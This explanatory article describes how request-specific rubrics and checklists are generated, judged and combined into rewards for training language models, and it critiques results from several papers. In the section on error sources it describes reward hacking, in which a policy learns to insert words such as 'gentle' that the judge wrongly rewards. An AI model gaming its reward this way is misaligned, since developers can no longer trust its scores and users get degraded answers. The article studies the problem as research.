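# Request-specific rubrics and checklists as rewards for reinforcement learning

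## What is a request-specific rubric, and what is it meant to capture?

A request-specific rubric is a list of criteria for judging responses to one particular request. The word comes from education, where teachers use rubrics to turn a general sense of good work into standards that another marker could apply, as Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. In research on language models, a human expert or a model writes the list, and another model marks each response against it. Developers use the marks to compare models or, increasingly since mid-2025, to train them. The approach is attractive mainly for requests whose answers no program can check, such as medical advice, essays and travel plans.

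### Training a language model with a reward

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, produces several responses to a request. A scoring procedure gives each response a number, called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely and responses like the low-scoring ones less likely. Over thousands of requests, the policy shifts towards whatever earns a high reward. The reward is the only measure of quality used in this process, so the result depends heavily on how the reward is produced.

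In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from a program that compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code against a test suite. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as especially effective for tasks with a clear right answer, but most of what people ask for has none. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), contractors sorted the requests that customers were sending to OpenAI's models. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of them, and classification and question answering about 18%. People surely use these systems differently now, but a request for a short story or a cover letter still has no single correct answer to check against.

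For such requests, Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model. About 40 contractors ranked alternative responses to the same request, and the researchers trained a model to predict those rankings and used its single overall score as the reward. The method worked well enough to become standard, but it has weaknesses. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and Gunjal and colleagues note that reward models tend to give higher scores for incidental features such as length and formatting. The score also comes without reasons, so a developer who sees a low score for a travel plan cannot tell whether the plan was dangerous or just uninteresting.

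Another option is to use a judge model, a general-purpose language model that receives the request, a response and grading instructions. Developers can ask it for an overall score out of ten, but this is again a number with no explanation. They can instead give it one criterion at a time and ask whether the response meets it, which requires someone to write the criteria.

### One request and its rubric

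A rubric for the request "Plan a half-day walk in Lisbon for my 80-year-old grandmother, in under 150 words" might have four criteria.

| Criterion | Importance | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Is under 150 words | Important | The request states it |
| Avoids steep hills and stairs | Essential | The grandmother's age and Lisbon's terrain imply it |
| Includes rest stops | Essential | Her age and the length of the walk imply it |
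| Names a café | Optional | The rubric writer added it |

The importance labels come from Gunjal and colleagues, who also use a fourth label, "Pitfall", for common errors that a response should avoid. Every line in the table works as a yes/no question, so this rubric is also a checklist by the definition in *AutoChecklist* (2026), which describes software for building and scoring such lists.

In practice, a program can check only the word limit. A judge model reads the plan and assesses the other criteria, including the one about hills, although a program could in principle test that one by extracting the route from the text and comparing it with an elevation map. Rubrics extend the exact checks used in mathematics, since, as Gunjal and colleagues point out, an answer key amounts to a rubric with a single criterion.

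In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) set a demanding standard for a checklist: a response should be acceptable if and only if it earns a "yes" on every item. The list must therefore cover most of what matters, and every item must follow from the request. The Lisbon rubric meets neither requirement. Nothing the requester wrote calls for a café, and no criterion covers the half-day, so a ten-minute loop around a flat square with a bench and a named café would get full marks.

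The two requirements also conflict. Staying close to the wording produces items that merely repeat the request, so a writer who wants a more complete rubric has to guess what the requester would want.

### Three things "intent" can mean

Developers often say that a model should do what the requester intends. "Intends" can refer to at least three things: the literal instruction, the implicit requirements, and the purpose behind the request.

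The literal instruction is what the words ask for, in this case a half-day walk in Lisbon suited to this grandmother, described in fewer than 150 words. An assistant that followed only the literal instruction could go badly wrong. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) illustrates the danger with King Midas, who received exactly what he asked for. A similar mistake here would be a 140-word plan for a half-day walk that goes straight up the steps to the castle.

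Implicit requirements are those a good response must meet even though the request does not state them. Some apply to every request, such as staying truthful and avoiding biased, toxic or otherwise harmful text, which are the examples Ouyang and colleagues give. Others are local to one request, such as the requirement about hills, which exists because of this woman's age and this city's streets. A request-specific rubric is most useful for local requirements, since no general list of good qualities would include them.

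A rubric may also be meant to capture the requester's purpose, meaning what they hope the response will bring about. If the grandmother grew up in Lisbon and wants to see her old street, which is steep, the "essential" criterion about hills would mark down the best available plan. If the family needs her out of the flat while they prepare a party, the length of the outing matters more than anything along the way. The wording of the request is the same in both cases. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) describes a further possibility, that an agent should do what a person would want if they were rational and informed. For example, a requester who has never been to Lisbon may ask for the picturesque old quarter without knowing how many stairs it has.

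A rubric writer who sees only the text can capture the literal instruction in full, although the missing half-day shows how easy it is to drop part of it. The writer can infer some of the implicit requirements from general knowledge of Lisbon and of people in their eighties, but that knowledge can mislead, because some 80-year-olds are keen hillwalkers. The writer can only guess at the purpose, based on what most people who send such a request want. A good guess will serve many requesters and fail the rest, and no one can tell from the rubric which requesters it will fail.

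Rubrics written by people also have this limit. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their contractors had not written the requests and could read a prompt differently from how its author meant it. The limit also affects the evidence on rubric quality. *RubricBench* (2026), a set of 1,147 response pairs with expert-written rubrics, required the experts to work from the instruction alone so that the responses being compared could not influence the criteria. This precaution is sensible, but it means that a generated rubric that matches the experts' list reflects a careful reading of the request, which may not be what the requester had in mind.

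### From fixed principles to rewards for each request

Researchers used written criteria to train language models before anyone tailored the criteria to single requests. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that answered factual questions and was trained to follow 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice." People tried to make the chatbot break one rule and then recorded whether it had. A model trained on those records supplied part of the reward. Asking about each rule separately gave the researchers more targeted judgments than a general question about harm would have.

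Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human labels for harmlessness with a language model's choices, but kept human labels for helpfulness. For each pair of responses, the model chose the less harmful one according to a principle from a list of about ten. Those choices trained the model that supplied the reward for harmlessness. Part of the motive was transparency, since a short list of principles is much easier to read and understand than tens of thousands of preference labels.

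Fixed lists are short and public, but they apply the same standards to the Lisbon walk as to a question about tax. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe the difference in terms of probability. A fixed constitution describes what quality usually consists of, before anyone has seen the request, and a request-specific rubric revises that description in light of the request. Gunjal and colleagues compared the two and found that training with a generic list, with items such as "response is concise", produced a worse model than training with rubrics written for each request. They attribute the result to requirements and typical errors that the generic items missed.

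Request-specific checklists were first used to evaluate models. In 2024, Cook and colleagues introduced TICK, which prompts a language model to extract a checklist from each instruction. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, followed in 2025. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, or nearly ten per conversation. The physicians worked in 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical language models. Few developers can afford that much expert time, and Chen and colleagues say this cost is the main reason developers turned to generated rubrics.

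In July 2025 two groups used such lists as training rewards. Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts. Viswanathan and colleagues generated checklists for 130,000 instructions taken from real chatbot conversations.

Sparrow and Constitutional AI both trained on their written rules, so Chen and colleagues simplify a little when they say that rubrics served mainly for evaluation up to 2023 and became rewards later. What was new in 2025 was fitting the reward to the individual request and having a model write the criteria at a scale no team of experts could match. Commercial systems probably use the practice too. Shan and Shao find signs of rubric-like criteria in the technical reports on four Chinese model families, Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, although they caution that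 developers only partly document these practices.

### Where error can enter

Errors can enter while someone writes the rubric, while a judge applies it, and while training pushes the policy towards a higher score.

A rubric writer can leave out something that matters, as with the half-day, or require something the requester doesn't care about. Omissions seem to be common. *From Cases to Criteria* (2026) compares generation methods on RubricBench, and the best one recovered about 46% of the criteria in the experts' rubrics. Other competent experts might also have left out some of the missing criteria, so the figure shows how well a method matches one reference list and is only an indirect measure of error.

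Judging can fail even when the criterion is sound. A judge may accept that a plan avoids steep hills because it promises "a gentle stroll through Alfama", although Alfama is one of the steepest quarters in the city. Or the plan may avoid stairs but climb a hill, and the judge gives full credit for a criterion that is only half met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found many cases of this second error. The paper also compared five candidate judge models with the majority verdict of three stronger ones. On medical prompts, the candidates' agreement with that majority ranged from 62% to 93%, so the choice of judge can matter a great deal.

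Optimisation makes both kinds of error worse. A judge that occasionally accepts the word "gentle" when it shouldn't does little harm in a one-off evaluation. During training, the policy produces thousands of responses, those containing "gentle" score higher, and the policy soon learns to call every route gentle, even the steep ones. Researchers call this reward hacking, where the measured reward goes up while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) treats it as the expected outcome of optimising hard against any fixed and imperfect measure.

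A better judge helps with only part of the problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy with a strong judge, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's, but judges given no rubric preferred the starting model's. The trained model had improved mostly on criteria that reward including particular content, and its responses had become less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

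## How is a rubric written from a request?

Procedures for writing a rubric differ mainly in what the writer, who may be a person or a model, sees. Some writers see only the request. Others also see sample responses, a reference answer, or two responses with the better one labeled. In the procedures behind the main training datasets, nobody asks the requester anything, so whatever the writer sees beyond the request is indirect evidence of what the requester wanted.

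### Working from the request alone

The simplest procedure is direct prompting, in which a developer gives a language model the request and asks it to write a list of yes/no questions, as in the 2024 TICK method. For the Lisbon walk, the model would turn "in under 150 words" into one question and might use general knowledge to add another about hills. This procedure takes little compute, and because the model sees only the request, the criteria cannot reflect the quirks of a particular response.

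A request often gives the rubric writer little to work with. An item that repeats part of the request, such as "Is the walk suitable for an 80-year-old?", leaves the judge to work out what makes a walk suitable, which the rubric was supposed to specify. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a different failure, called rubric drift, in which a writer who sees only the request may produce criteria that are generic, invented or unconnected to what models write in response. "Is the plan engaging?" would be generic, since it fits nearly any request for a plan.

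### Adding responses that fail

Viswanathan and colleagues developed a candidate-based method to find more of the requirements in each request. They define a requirement as any aspect of an instruction whose absence makes a response fail, so they show the model that writes the checklist some failures. First, several models of different strength answer the request. Then a stronger model reads the request and the answers and writes a checklist of all the ways the answers could fail, with an importance weight from 0 to 100 for each item. If one of the sample plans for Lisbon took only ten minutes to walk, the stronger model would probably add a question about the half-day, which the four-item Lisbon rubric lacked.

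The group wrote its 130,000 checklists this way and called the dataset WildChecklists. The instructions come from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers left out conversations that were toxic, not in English or longer than two turns. Four small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, generated the sample responses, and the 72-billion-parameter version wrote the checklists. When a program could test an item exactly, such as whether a text contains any Arabic, a model also wrote the program. To avoid approximate tests, the researchers advised the model to decline to write a program about 95% of the time.

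The examples in the paper are short. For a request to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish, the two items are whether the text is in Spanish and whether the translation is accurate and complete. A question about how dyspraxia, a coordination disorder, affects incident command in the fire service has five items. Two are whether the text explains the effects and whether it covers several of them. The other three, which the requester didn't mention, are whether the text flows logically, leaves out irrelevant information and is concise. These three may be sensible guesses about what any explanatory text needs, or they may have been added because the sample responses rambled.

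One more item is added for every instruction. In early experiments, training on the generated items alone sometimes led the policy to write a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers therefore added a "universal requirement", with the full weight of 100, that a response address the request directly, without off-topic material, and match its context and tone. The generated items perhaps missed this because they were written by looking for failures, and even a weak model usually attempts the task.

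### Direct and candidate-based checklists compared

Before training anything, Viswanathan and colleagues rated both kinds of checklist for naturalness, comprehensiveness, objectiveness and atomicity. They used InFoBench, a benchmark of 500 instructions with detailed constraints. They rated the checklists for 50 of the easier instructions by hand and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate those for all 500. Naturalness means that the items follow from the request, and comprehensiveness that together they cover most of what matters. The Lisbon rubric failed both of these requirements. Objectiveness means that the items suit automatic checking, and atomicity that each tests a single thing.

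| Rating (%) | GPT-4o: direct | GPT-4o: candidate-based | By hand: direct | By hand: candidate-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall | 40.6 | 51.2 | 38.0 | 56.0 |
| Comprehensiveness | 69.2 | 64.8 | 74.0 | 82.0 |
| Naturalness | 88.0 | 85.1 | 94.9 | 93.9 |
| Atomicity | 98.6 | 99.0 | 68.0 | 90.0 |
| Objectiveness | 88.9 | 89.7 | 88.5 | 91.9 |

The candidate-based lists score higher overall in both sets of ratings. The paper describes the trends as consistent, but the ratings for comprehensiveness conflict. The researchers, rating by hand, found the candidate-based lists more complete by 8 points, while GPT-4o rated them less complete by more than 4. Better coverage was one of the main reasons for showing the writer failures. The two evaluations used different instructions, which may explain the reversal. A few failures may reveal most of what matters in an easy instruction, but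 in a harder one with many constraints, a writer who concentrates on what went wrong could overlook the constraints that the samples happened to meet.

The manual ratings also cover only 50 instructions. If the percentages are shares of those 50, the candidate-based list won 28 times and the direct one 19 times, a margin that could easily arise by chance. GPT-4o's overall preference is less likely to be due to chance, but it comes from a single model, and GPT-4o's ratings showed little of the 22-point difference in atomicity that the researchers found.

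Training gives a more practical comparison. The group trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each kind of checklist and tested the resulting models on InFoBench, IFEval and FollowBench. IFEval mostly tests format constraints. FollowBench has two scores, the share of constraints that responses meet and the share of responses that meet all of their constraints.

| Model | IFEval, average | InFoBench | FollowBench, constraints met | FollowBench, all constraints met |
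|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 71.4 |
| Trained on direct checklists | 75.8 | 84.3 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| Trained on candidate-based checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 75.3 |

Candidate-based checklists did better on IFEval and FollowBench, and the two methods tied on InFoBench. The paper gives an IFEval average of 76.9 for direct checklists, but the four component scores average 75.8, the figure in the table. The correction strengthens the researchers' case, since training on direct checklists lowered all four IFEval scores below the starting model's.

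Viswanathan and colleagues call candidate-based checklists "crucial" to making the method work, which is too strong for InFoBench, where either kind of checklist added about six points. They report no measure of spread for the scores, and they attribute slight differences on IFEval to noise. They mention importance weights only when describing the candidate-based method, so the weights may account for part of that method's advantage. They also suggest that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's earlier instruction training played a role, because a checklist that mostly restates the request contained little new to the model, while a list of observed failures contained more. If so, the advantage depends on the policy as well as on the quality of the checklist.

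### Adding a reference answer

A reference answer lets the rubric writer work from one good response instead of several flawed ones. Gunjal and colleagues had two OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, write rubrics from a medical or scientific question and an answer by an expert or a stronger model. Each rubric item has a short title, a one-sentence description, an importance label and a weight. The instructions reserve the label "Essential" for critical facts or safety checks, without which the response is invalid. The models must describe exactly what to look for, so that a reader with no medical training could apply each item. The finished rubrics average 7.5 items, and the instructions allowed 7 to 20.

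An example from the medical dataset shows how much a reference answer can contribute to a rubric. A 65 kg man has severe metabolic acidosis, an excess of acid in the blood, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer uses a formula to calculate a total of 780 milliequivalents (mEq), then recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric has an Essential item for applying the formula and another for recommending about 150 mEq.

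A writer who saw only the question could have produced the item about the formula, but probably not the one about 150 mEq. If 150 is the right first dose, that item is far more useful than "recommends a safe dose". But if clinicians would accept a range, a response with another equally defensible dose fails an Essential criterion only because the one reference answer gives 150. Gunjal and colleagues had told the writer to use the reference only as guidance, but the writer still made its dose a requirement.

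A short reference answer contributes much less to the rubric. For a question about the solubility of boric acid, the reference answer is a single sentence, which states that the acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. That sentence accounts for one of the seven criteria. The writer took several of the others from the question, including an Important item that copies the word "immulcifiers", presumably a misspelling of "emulsifiers".

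To measure what references are worth, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on roughly 4,000 HealthBench prompts under several conditions and tested each resulting model on 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts. HealthBench suits this test because clinicians have vetted an ideal answer for 4,203 of its 5,000 prompts. Gunjal and colleagues obtained these scores:

| What the policy learned from | HealthBench score |
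|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers, with no reward | 20.4% |
| A judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| A judge's overall score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Generated rubrics, written without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Generated rubrics, written with reference answers | 35.9% |

Showing the rubric writer a reference answer raised the score from 32.0% to 35.9%. Rubrics without references did about as well as references alone, and combining the two did better.

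The weakest rubric variant, in which the rubric writer saw no reference, beats the reference-based score by 0.3 points. The October 2025 version of the paper claims that even this variant "significantly surpasses" that score, but the first version reported spreads of up to about one point for similar training runs tested on the same 1,000 prompts, so 0.3 could easily be noise. The result also depends on which model writes the rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues tried six models as rubric writers without references, all from 2024 or early 2025. GPT-4o's rubrics led to the best score, 34.2%, and Qwen-32B-Instruct's led to the worst, 31.1%, which is below the reference-based score. Size alone did not decide the order, since the smaller Qwen-7B-Instruct's rubrics led to 31.9%.

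The paper's ICLR 2026 version has a more careful abstract, in which Gunjal and colleagues claim relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench over judges that give an overall score directly and do not mention the reference-based score. A third-party summary on the website Paper Notes attributes the same six figures to this version, so the margin is apparently still 0.3 points.

Generated rubrics with references also finished 1.1 points ahead of human-written ones, but this is weak evidence that models write better rubrics than physicians. Elsewhere in the October 2025 version, a policy trained on rubrics that o3-mini wrote with references scores 37.2%, against 35.9% in this comparison. That gap is larger than the 1.1-point lead, and it may come from only a slight difference in training prompts. It is still impressive that the generated rubrics did about as well as the human-written ones,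 because HealthBench scores responses against physicians' criteria and so should favour a policy trained on similar criteria. But the generated rubrics drew on answers that clinicians had vetted, and without those answers they finished nearly three points behind the human-written ones.

Gunjal and colleagues also tested which items the writer should include. Keeping only the Essential items reduced the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, so the less important criteria seem to have helped. Removing the Pitfall items made no difference. They suggest that it is hard for a writer to anticipate how a model will go wrong. A reference answer doesn't help much with that, but the candidate-based method shows the writer actual mistakes.

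### Contrasting preferred and rejected responses

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the writer a request with two or more responses in order of preference, and the writer has to find criteria that explain the order. It produces "hard rules", which are explicit constraints in the request, and "principles", which are unstated qualities that distinguish the stronger responses. For a request to describe a vivid character in fewer than two paragraphs, the paragraph limit is a hard rule, and "Remain cohesive and focused" is a principle.

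Comparing a preferred response with a rejected one makes some implicit requirements easier to find. If the preferred Lisbon plan has a bench every few streets and the rejected one has none, the writer can infer that rest stops matter, even if they wouldn't have thought of them otherwise. But if the preferred plan also opens with a cheerful greeting, the writer might wrongly conclude that greetings matter too.

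A filter removes some of the bad inferences. The model that wrote the rubric rereads the responses and uses the rubric to pick the better one of each pair. The researchers discard the rubric if fewer than half of its verdicts match the original labels, and they keep only the pairs whose verdicts match. When a request has just two responses, there is only one comparison, and random guessing would pass it half the time. The greeting criterion would probably pass too, because it favours the response with the better label. The filter therefore catches rubrics that contradict the preference, but not those that match it by coincidence.

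This procedure depends heavily on the labels, many of which do not come from people. For their scientific and medical questions, Liu and colleagues had several models write responses and then ranked the responses with two existing reward models. In one instruction-following dataset, the preferred response is the one that passes every checking program. In UltraFeedback, another large source, it is the one with the highest score from a language model. If a reward model favours long answers, that bias can therefore end up in the rubric as a reasonable-sounding principle about thoroughness. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may carry over biases from the underlying models and datasets, particularly on subjective or culturally sensitive points.

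They used the surviving rubrics, which were written with access to responses, to train a smaller model that writes rubrics from the request alone.

### Combining several writers and raising the standard

Li and colleagues, mostly at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, combined several of these ideas to write rubrics for about 110,000 requests. The resulting dataset, RubricHub, covers science, medicine, writing, instruction following and general chat. Their procedure, called coarse-to-fine generation, has three stages.

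1. A model reads the request, a sample response and a set of general principles for good rubrics, and drafts criteria. The sample response is there to prevent rubric drift.
2. Several different models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, produce drafts in this way. A further prompt merges the drafts, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts, so that no single model's blind spots determine the result.
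3. A model examines two responses that score highly on the drafts, looks for what could lift an excellent response to an exceptional one, and adds stricter criteria. The paper's example replaces "Is the code correct?" with a question about whether the code handles an edge case within a certain running time.

The rubrics average more than 30 criteria per request in writing and medicine. They are also hard to satisfy. Qwen3-235B, a strong open model, earns only about 60% of the available points. Li and colleagues see this as useful because it leaves room for improvement through training. A low score can also mean that the rubric includes criteria that don't matter to the requester. For example, someone who wants a script to sort twenty file names will not care about its running time.

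To compare their procedure with the earlier one, the researchers rewrote the rubrics for the questions in Gunjal and colleagues' datasets and trained Qwen3-14B-Base on each version. The HealthBench score was 47.7 with the original rubrics and 62.1 with the new ones. But GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview are also much stronger rubric writers than o3-mini and GPT-4o, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from the three stages and how much from better models.

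A rubric can also be too long. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, point out that unnecessary criteria add to the work of checking and may dilute the essential ones. If every criterion had the same weight, a plan that failed the steep-hills criterion by sending the grandmother up the castle steps would lose a quarter of its marks under the four-item Lisbon rubric, but only about 3% under a rubric with 30 items. Unequal weights can prevent this, but only if the writer sets them well.

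### Human authors

People who write rubrics usually draw on both the request and their professional experience. A physician who has seen patients misread dosage instructions can write a criterion about clarity that no sample response would have suggested. Collecting such knowledge is expensive, as HealthBench shows, and it concerns patients or clients in general rather than the person who made the request.

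People can also take part without writing the whole list. *Rubricon* (2026), a paper on generating and refining rubrics, describes five approaches that the AutoChecklist software distinguishes: direct prompting, contrastive generation, extracting criteria from existing feedback, breaking down a set of predefined dimensions, and building the list interactively with feedback from people and models. The interactive approach could in principle include the requester, who would only have to say that the café is unnecessary or that the grandmother likes hills. This isn't possible with 130,000 logged instructions, because the people who wrote them have long since left the conversation.

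### What sample responses add and distort

RubricBench and RubricHub differ on whether a rubric's writer should see a sample response. RubricBench had experts write rubrics without seeing any, while RubricHub requires showing the writer one to prevent rubric drift.

When a rubric will be used for training, there is a good argument for showing its writer some responses to the request first. A criterion that every response meets, or that none meets, cannot help the training algorithm tell better responses from worse ones. A writer who has seen how responses differ can concentrate on criteria that separate them.

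It then matters which responses the writer sees. The candidate responses behind WildChecklists came from models no larger than the one later trained, so their failures were probably close to those that training had to correct. A much stronger policy would already avoid most of these failures and would learn little from the checklists. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang et al., 2026) argues that the writer should compare responses that are both excellent and diverse, because a policy under training eventually reaches a level where the criteria must tell excellent responses apart. RubricHub's third stage similarly shows the writer two high-scoring responses. But the draft rubric determines which responses score highly, so if it overvalues detail, the writer will see detailed responses and look for what makes them exceptional.

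Criteria written from sample responses may describe the samples more than the request. In the bicarbonate example, the dose in a single reference answer became a requirement for all responses. The writer can also miss a requirement when the samples are too alike. If every sample plan for Lisbon starts at the same famous square, the writer may never ask whether the grandmother can get there. Diverse samples reduce this problem, but models trained on similar data often make similar choices.

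Viswanathan and colleagues' naturalness ratings roughly indicate the size of the distortion. Candidate-based checklists scored 1 point lower than direct ones when rated by hand and about 3 points lower when rated by GPT-4o, which suggests that few items stray far from the instruction. Raters can spot a criterion plainly unrelated to the request, but they are less likely to catch one that sounds reasonable and that this requester would have rejected, such as the demand for concision in the answer about dyspraxia.

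## How does a rubric become a reward?

A training algorithm needs a numerical reward, so anyone training with a rubric must decide how to score a response on each criterion and how to combine the scores. These decisions can change which responses the policy learns to produce, even when the rubric stays the same.

### Marking each criterion

The simplest mark is a yes or no from a judge model. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes scoring software that calls the judge separately for each criterion, because a judge that assesses several qualities at once may let its impression of one affect the others. Other systems use graded marks, which suit criteria that a response can partly meet. For example, a Lisbon plan might avoid stairs but climb one hill. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, the judge gives a mark from 0 to 100.

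The same judge can give the same response different marks, so Viswanathan and colleagues average 25 marks from their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, for each response on each criterion. If a criterion has a checking program, they convert the program's verdict to 0 or 100 and average that with the judge's mark. This limits the harm when a program is too crude. For the Spanish translation request, the program gave 100 to a garbled reply in several scripts, but the judge gave it 0.

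Averaging the judge's score with the program's also weakens exact checks. If a Lisbon plan breaks the word limit by running to 160 words, the program gives it 0 for length, but if the judge miscounts and gives it 90, the plan still gets 45. The benefit of the programs also depends on the model. When Viswanathan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with both kinds of score, it met all the constraints in 75.3% of cases on FollowBench, against 73.8% without the programs and 73.6% without the judge. The base model, which has had no instruction training, reached 55.3% when trained without the programs and 51.7% with them.

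Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, train a model to answer questions about images. Many of the questions have a known answer. A language model extracts a value from the response, such as a time or a number, without seeing the correct value. A program then compares the two values and alone decides whether the response meets the criterion. About 61% of the criteria in the data for their scoring model worked this way. Without the program, the scoring model wrongly gave credit more often to responses that never stated a final answer (15.1%, compared with 11.5% with the program), while its accuracy on ordinary responses barely changed.

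### Adding up the marks

Gunjal and colleagues turn yes/no marks into a reward with a weighted average, which they call explicit aggregation:

reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here k is the number of criteria, each w is a criterion's weight, and each s is 1 if the response meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers set the weights by hand, at 1.0 for Essential items, 0.7 for Important ones and 0.3 for Optional ones. In the Lisbon rubric, the word limit is therefore worth 0.7 points, avoiding steep hills 1.0, rest stops 1.0 and the café 0.3, for a total of 3.0.

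Suppose one plan sends the grandmother up the castle steps but includes rest stops, stays under 150 words and names a café. It earns 2.0 of the 3.0 points, so its reward is 0.67. Another plan keeps to flat streets and includes rest stops, but it is 170 words long and names no café. It also earns 2.0 points, so it gets the same reward. The family could use the second plan unchanged, while the castle plan might be dangerous.

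The rewards match because, in a weighted sum, success on any criterion can make up for failure on any other. Doubling the weight on hills would give the castle plan a reward of 0.50 and the long one 0.75. In a long rubric, though, even a heavily weighted criterion can have little effect on the reward.

Some rubrics also list faults, with negative weights. Rao and Callison-Burch subtract a penalty for each fault the judge finds and divide by the positive weights only:

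reward = (weights of criteria met − penalties for faults found) / (sum of positive weights)

They set any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. If the Lisbon rubric had an extra penalty of 1.0 for using the castle steps, the castle plan would fall from 0.67 to 0.33. The drawback of the floor at 0 is that further faults do not lower the result once the penalties have cancelled a response's points.

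The sign of a criterion is easy to get wrong. In Gunjal and colleagues' bicarbonate rubric, an item with weight −1 describes the fault of failing to mention the risks of rapid correction. In their boric acid rubric, an item with the same weight is an instruction to avoid a certain mistake. A program that applied the weights literally would deduct points from answers that avoided the mistake. For explicit aggregation, the researchers instead phrase pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", and give each a weight of 0.9.

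### Making some failures decisive

All-or-nothing scoring gives a reward of 1 to a response that meets every criterion and 0 to any other. The castle plan can no longer make up for its climb by meeting other criteria, but the long plan also gets 0, the same as a blank page would.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, compared three rewards for training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick: an all-or-nothing reward, the fraction of criteria met, and an equal mix of the two. They tested each trained model on their own benchmark, in which experts wrote both the prompts and the rubrics.

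| Reward used in training | Single-turn requests | Multi-turn requests | System instructions | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Equal mix | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Fraction of criteria met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

All-or-nothing training has the best average, but the benchmark scores responses the same way, counting one as correct only if it meets every criterion. The result therefore does not show that people would prefer the model's responses.

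The table also seems to contain mistakes. The three scores for the equal mix average 52.8, but the table lists the average as 55.7, which is the mix's single-turn score, so the mix probably came last. The scores for the fractional reward also look odd, because no other model in the paper does better on multi-turn requests than on single-turn ones. If someone swapped those two scores by mistake, all-or-nothing training scored highest in every category.

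A judge's mistakes on individual criteria should do more harm to an all-or-nothing reward than to a fractional one. If a judge is right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a perfect response gets full marks only about 70% of the time with seven criteria and about 21% of the time with 30. With seven equally weighted criteria, a single mistake takes away the response's whole all-or-nothing reward but only a seventh of its fractional one. He and colleagues suggest that such mistakes may make the fractional reward noisier, but their other explanation, that the strict reward pushes the model to satisfy the whole list, is more convincing.

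Yu and colleagues calculate a weighted sum but set the reward to 0 if the response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. This compromise suits the Lisbon case because the castle plan gets 0 and the long plan keeps its 0.67. The result depends heavily on the Essential labels being right, since a plan that includes a visit to the grandmother's steep old street would get 0.

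### Leaving the combination to the judge

A developer can avoid choosing a formula by giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation. Their judge reads the request, the response and all the criteria with their importance labels, then rates the response from 1 to 10. The researchers rescale this rating to between 0 and 1. They tell the judge to consider the criteria together, but they don't tell it how to trade one off against another. A sensible judge could give the castle plan a 3 and the long plan an 8, but this isn't guaranteed.

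Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, and they describe fixed weighted sums as potentially brittle. However, they seem to have tried only one set of hand-picked weights, so they may have shown only that those weights were poor. The importance labels may not have helped the judge much either. When the researchers removed them, the HealthBench score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%, which could be noise but is not evidence that the labels were useful.

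This method also requires fewer judgments. Scoring 16 responses on a 30-item rubric takes 480 verdicts if each criterion gets its own call, but only 16 if each response gets one overall mark. Like any overall score, though, the mark doesn't show why a response received it. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that explicit weights are easier to interpret, and they leave the choice between the two methods to developers.

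### Updating the policy with GRPO

Gunjal and colleagues train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares responses to the same request. The policy writes a group of responses, 16 in their experiments, and the algorithm calculates an advantage for each:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, and the size of the change grows with the size of the advantage. The updated policy generates the next group of responses, so the model learns from its own current responses, which is called on-policy training. Developers often subtract a penalty when the policy moves far from its starting point. Shan and Shao include this penalty in their general objective, but Yu and colleagues train without one.

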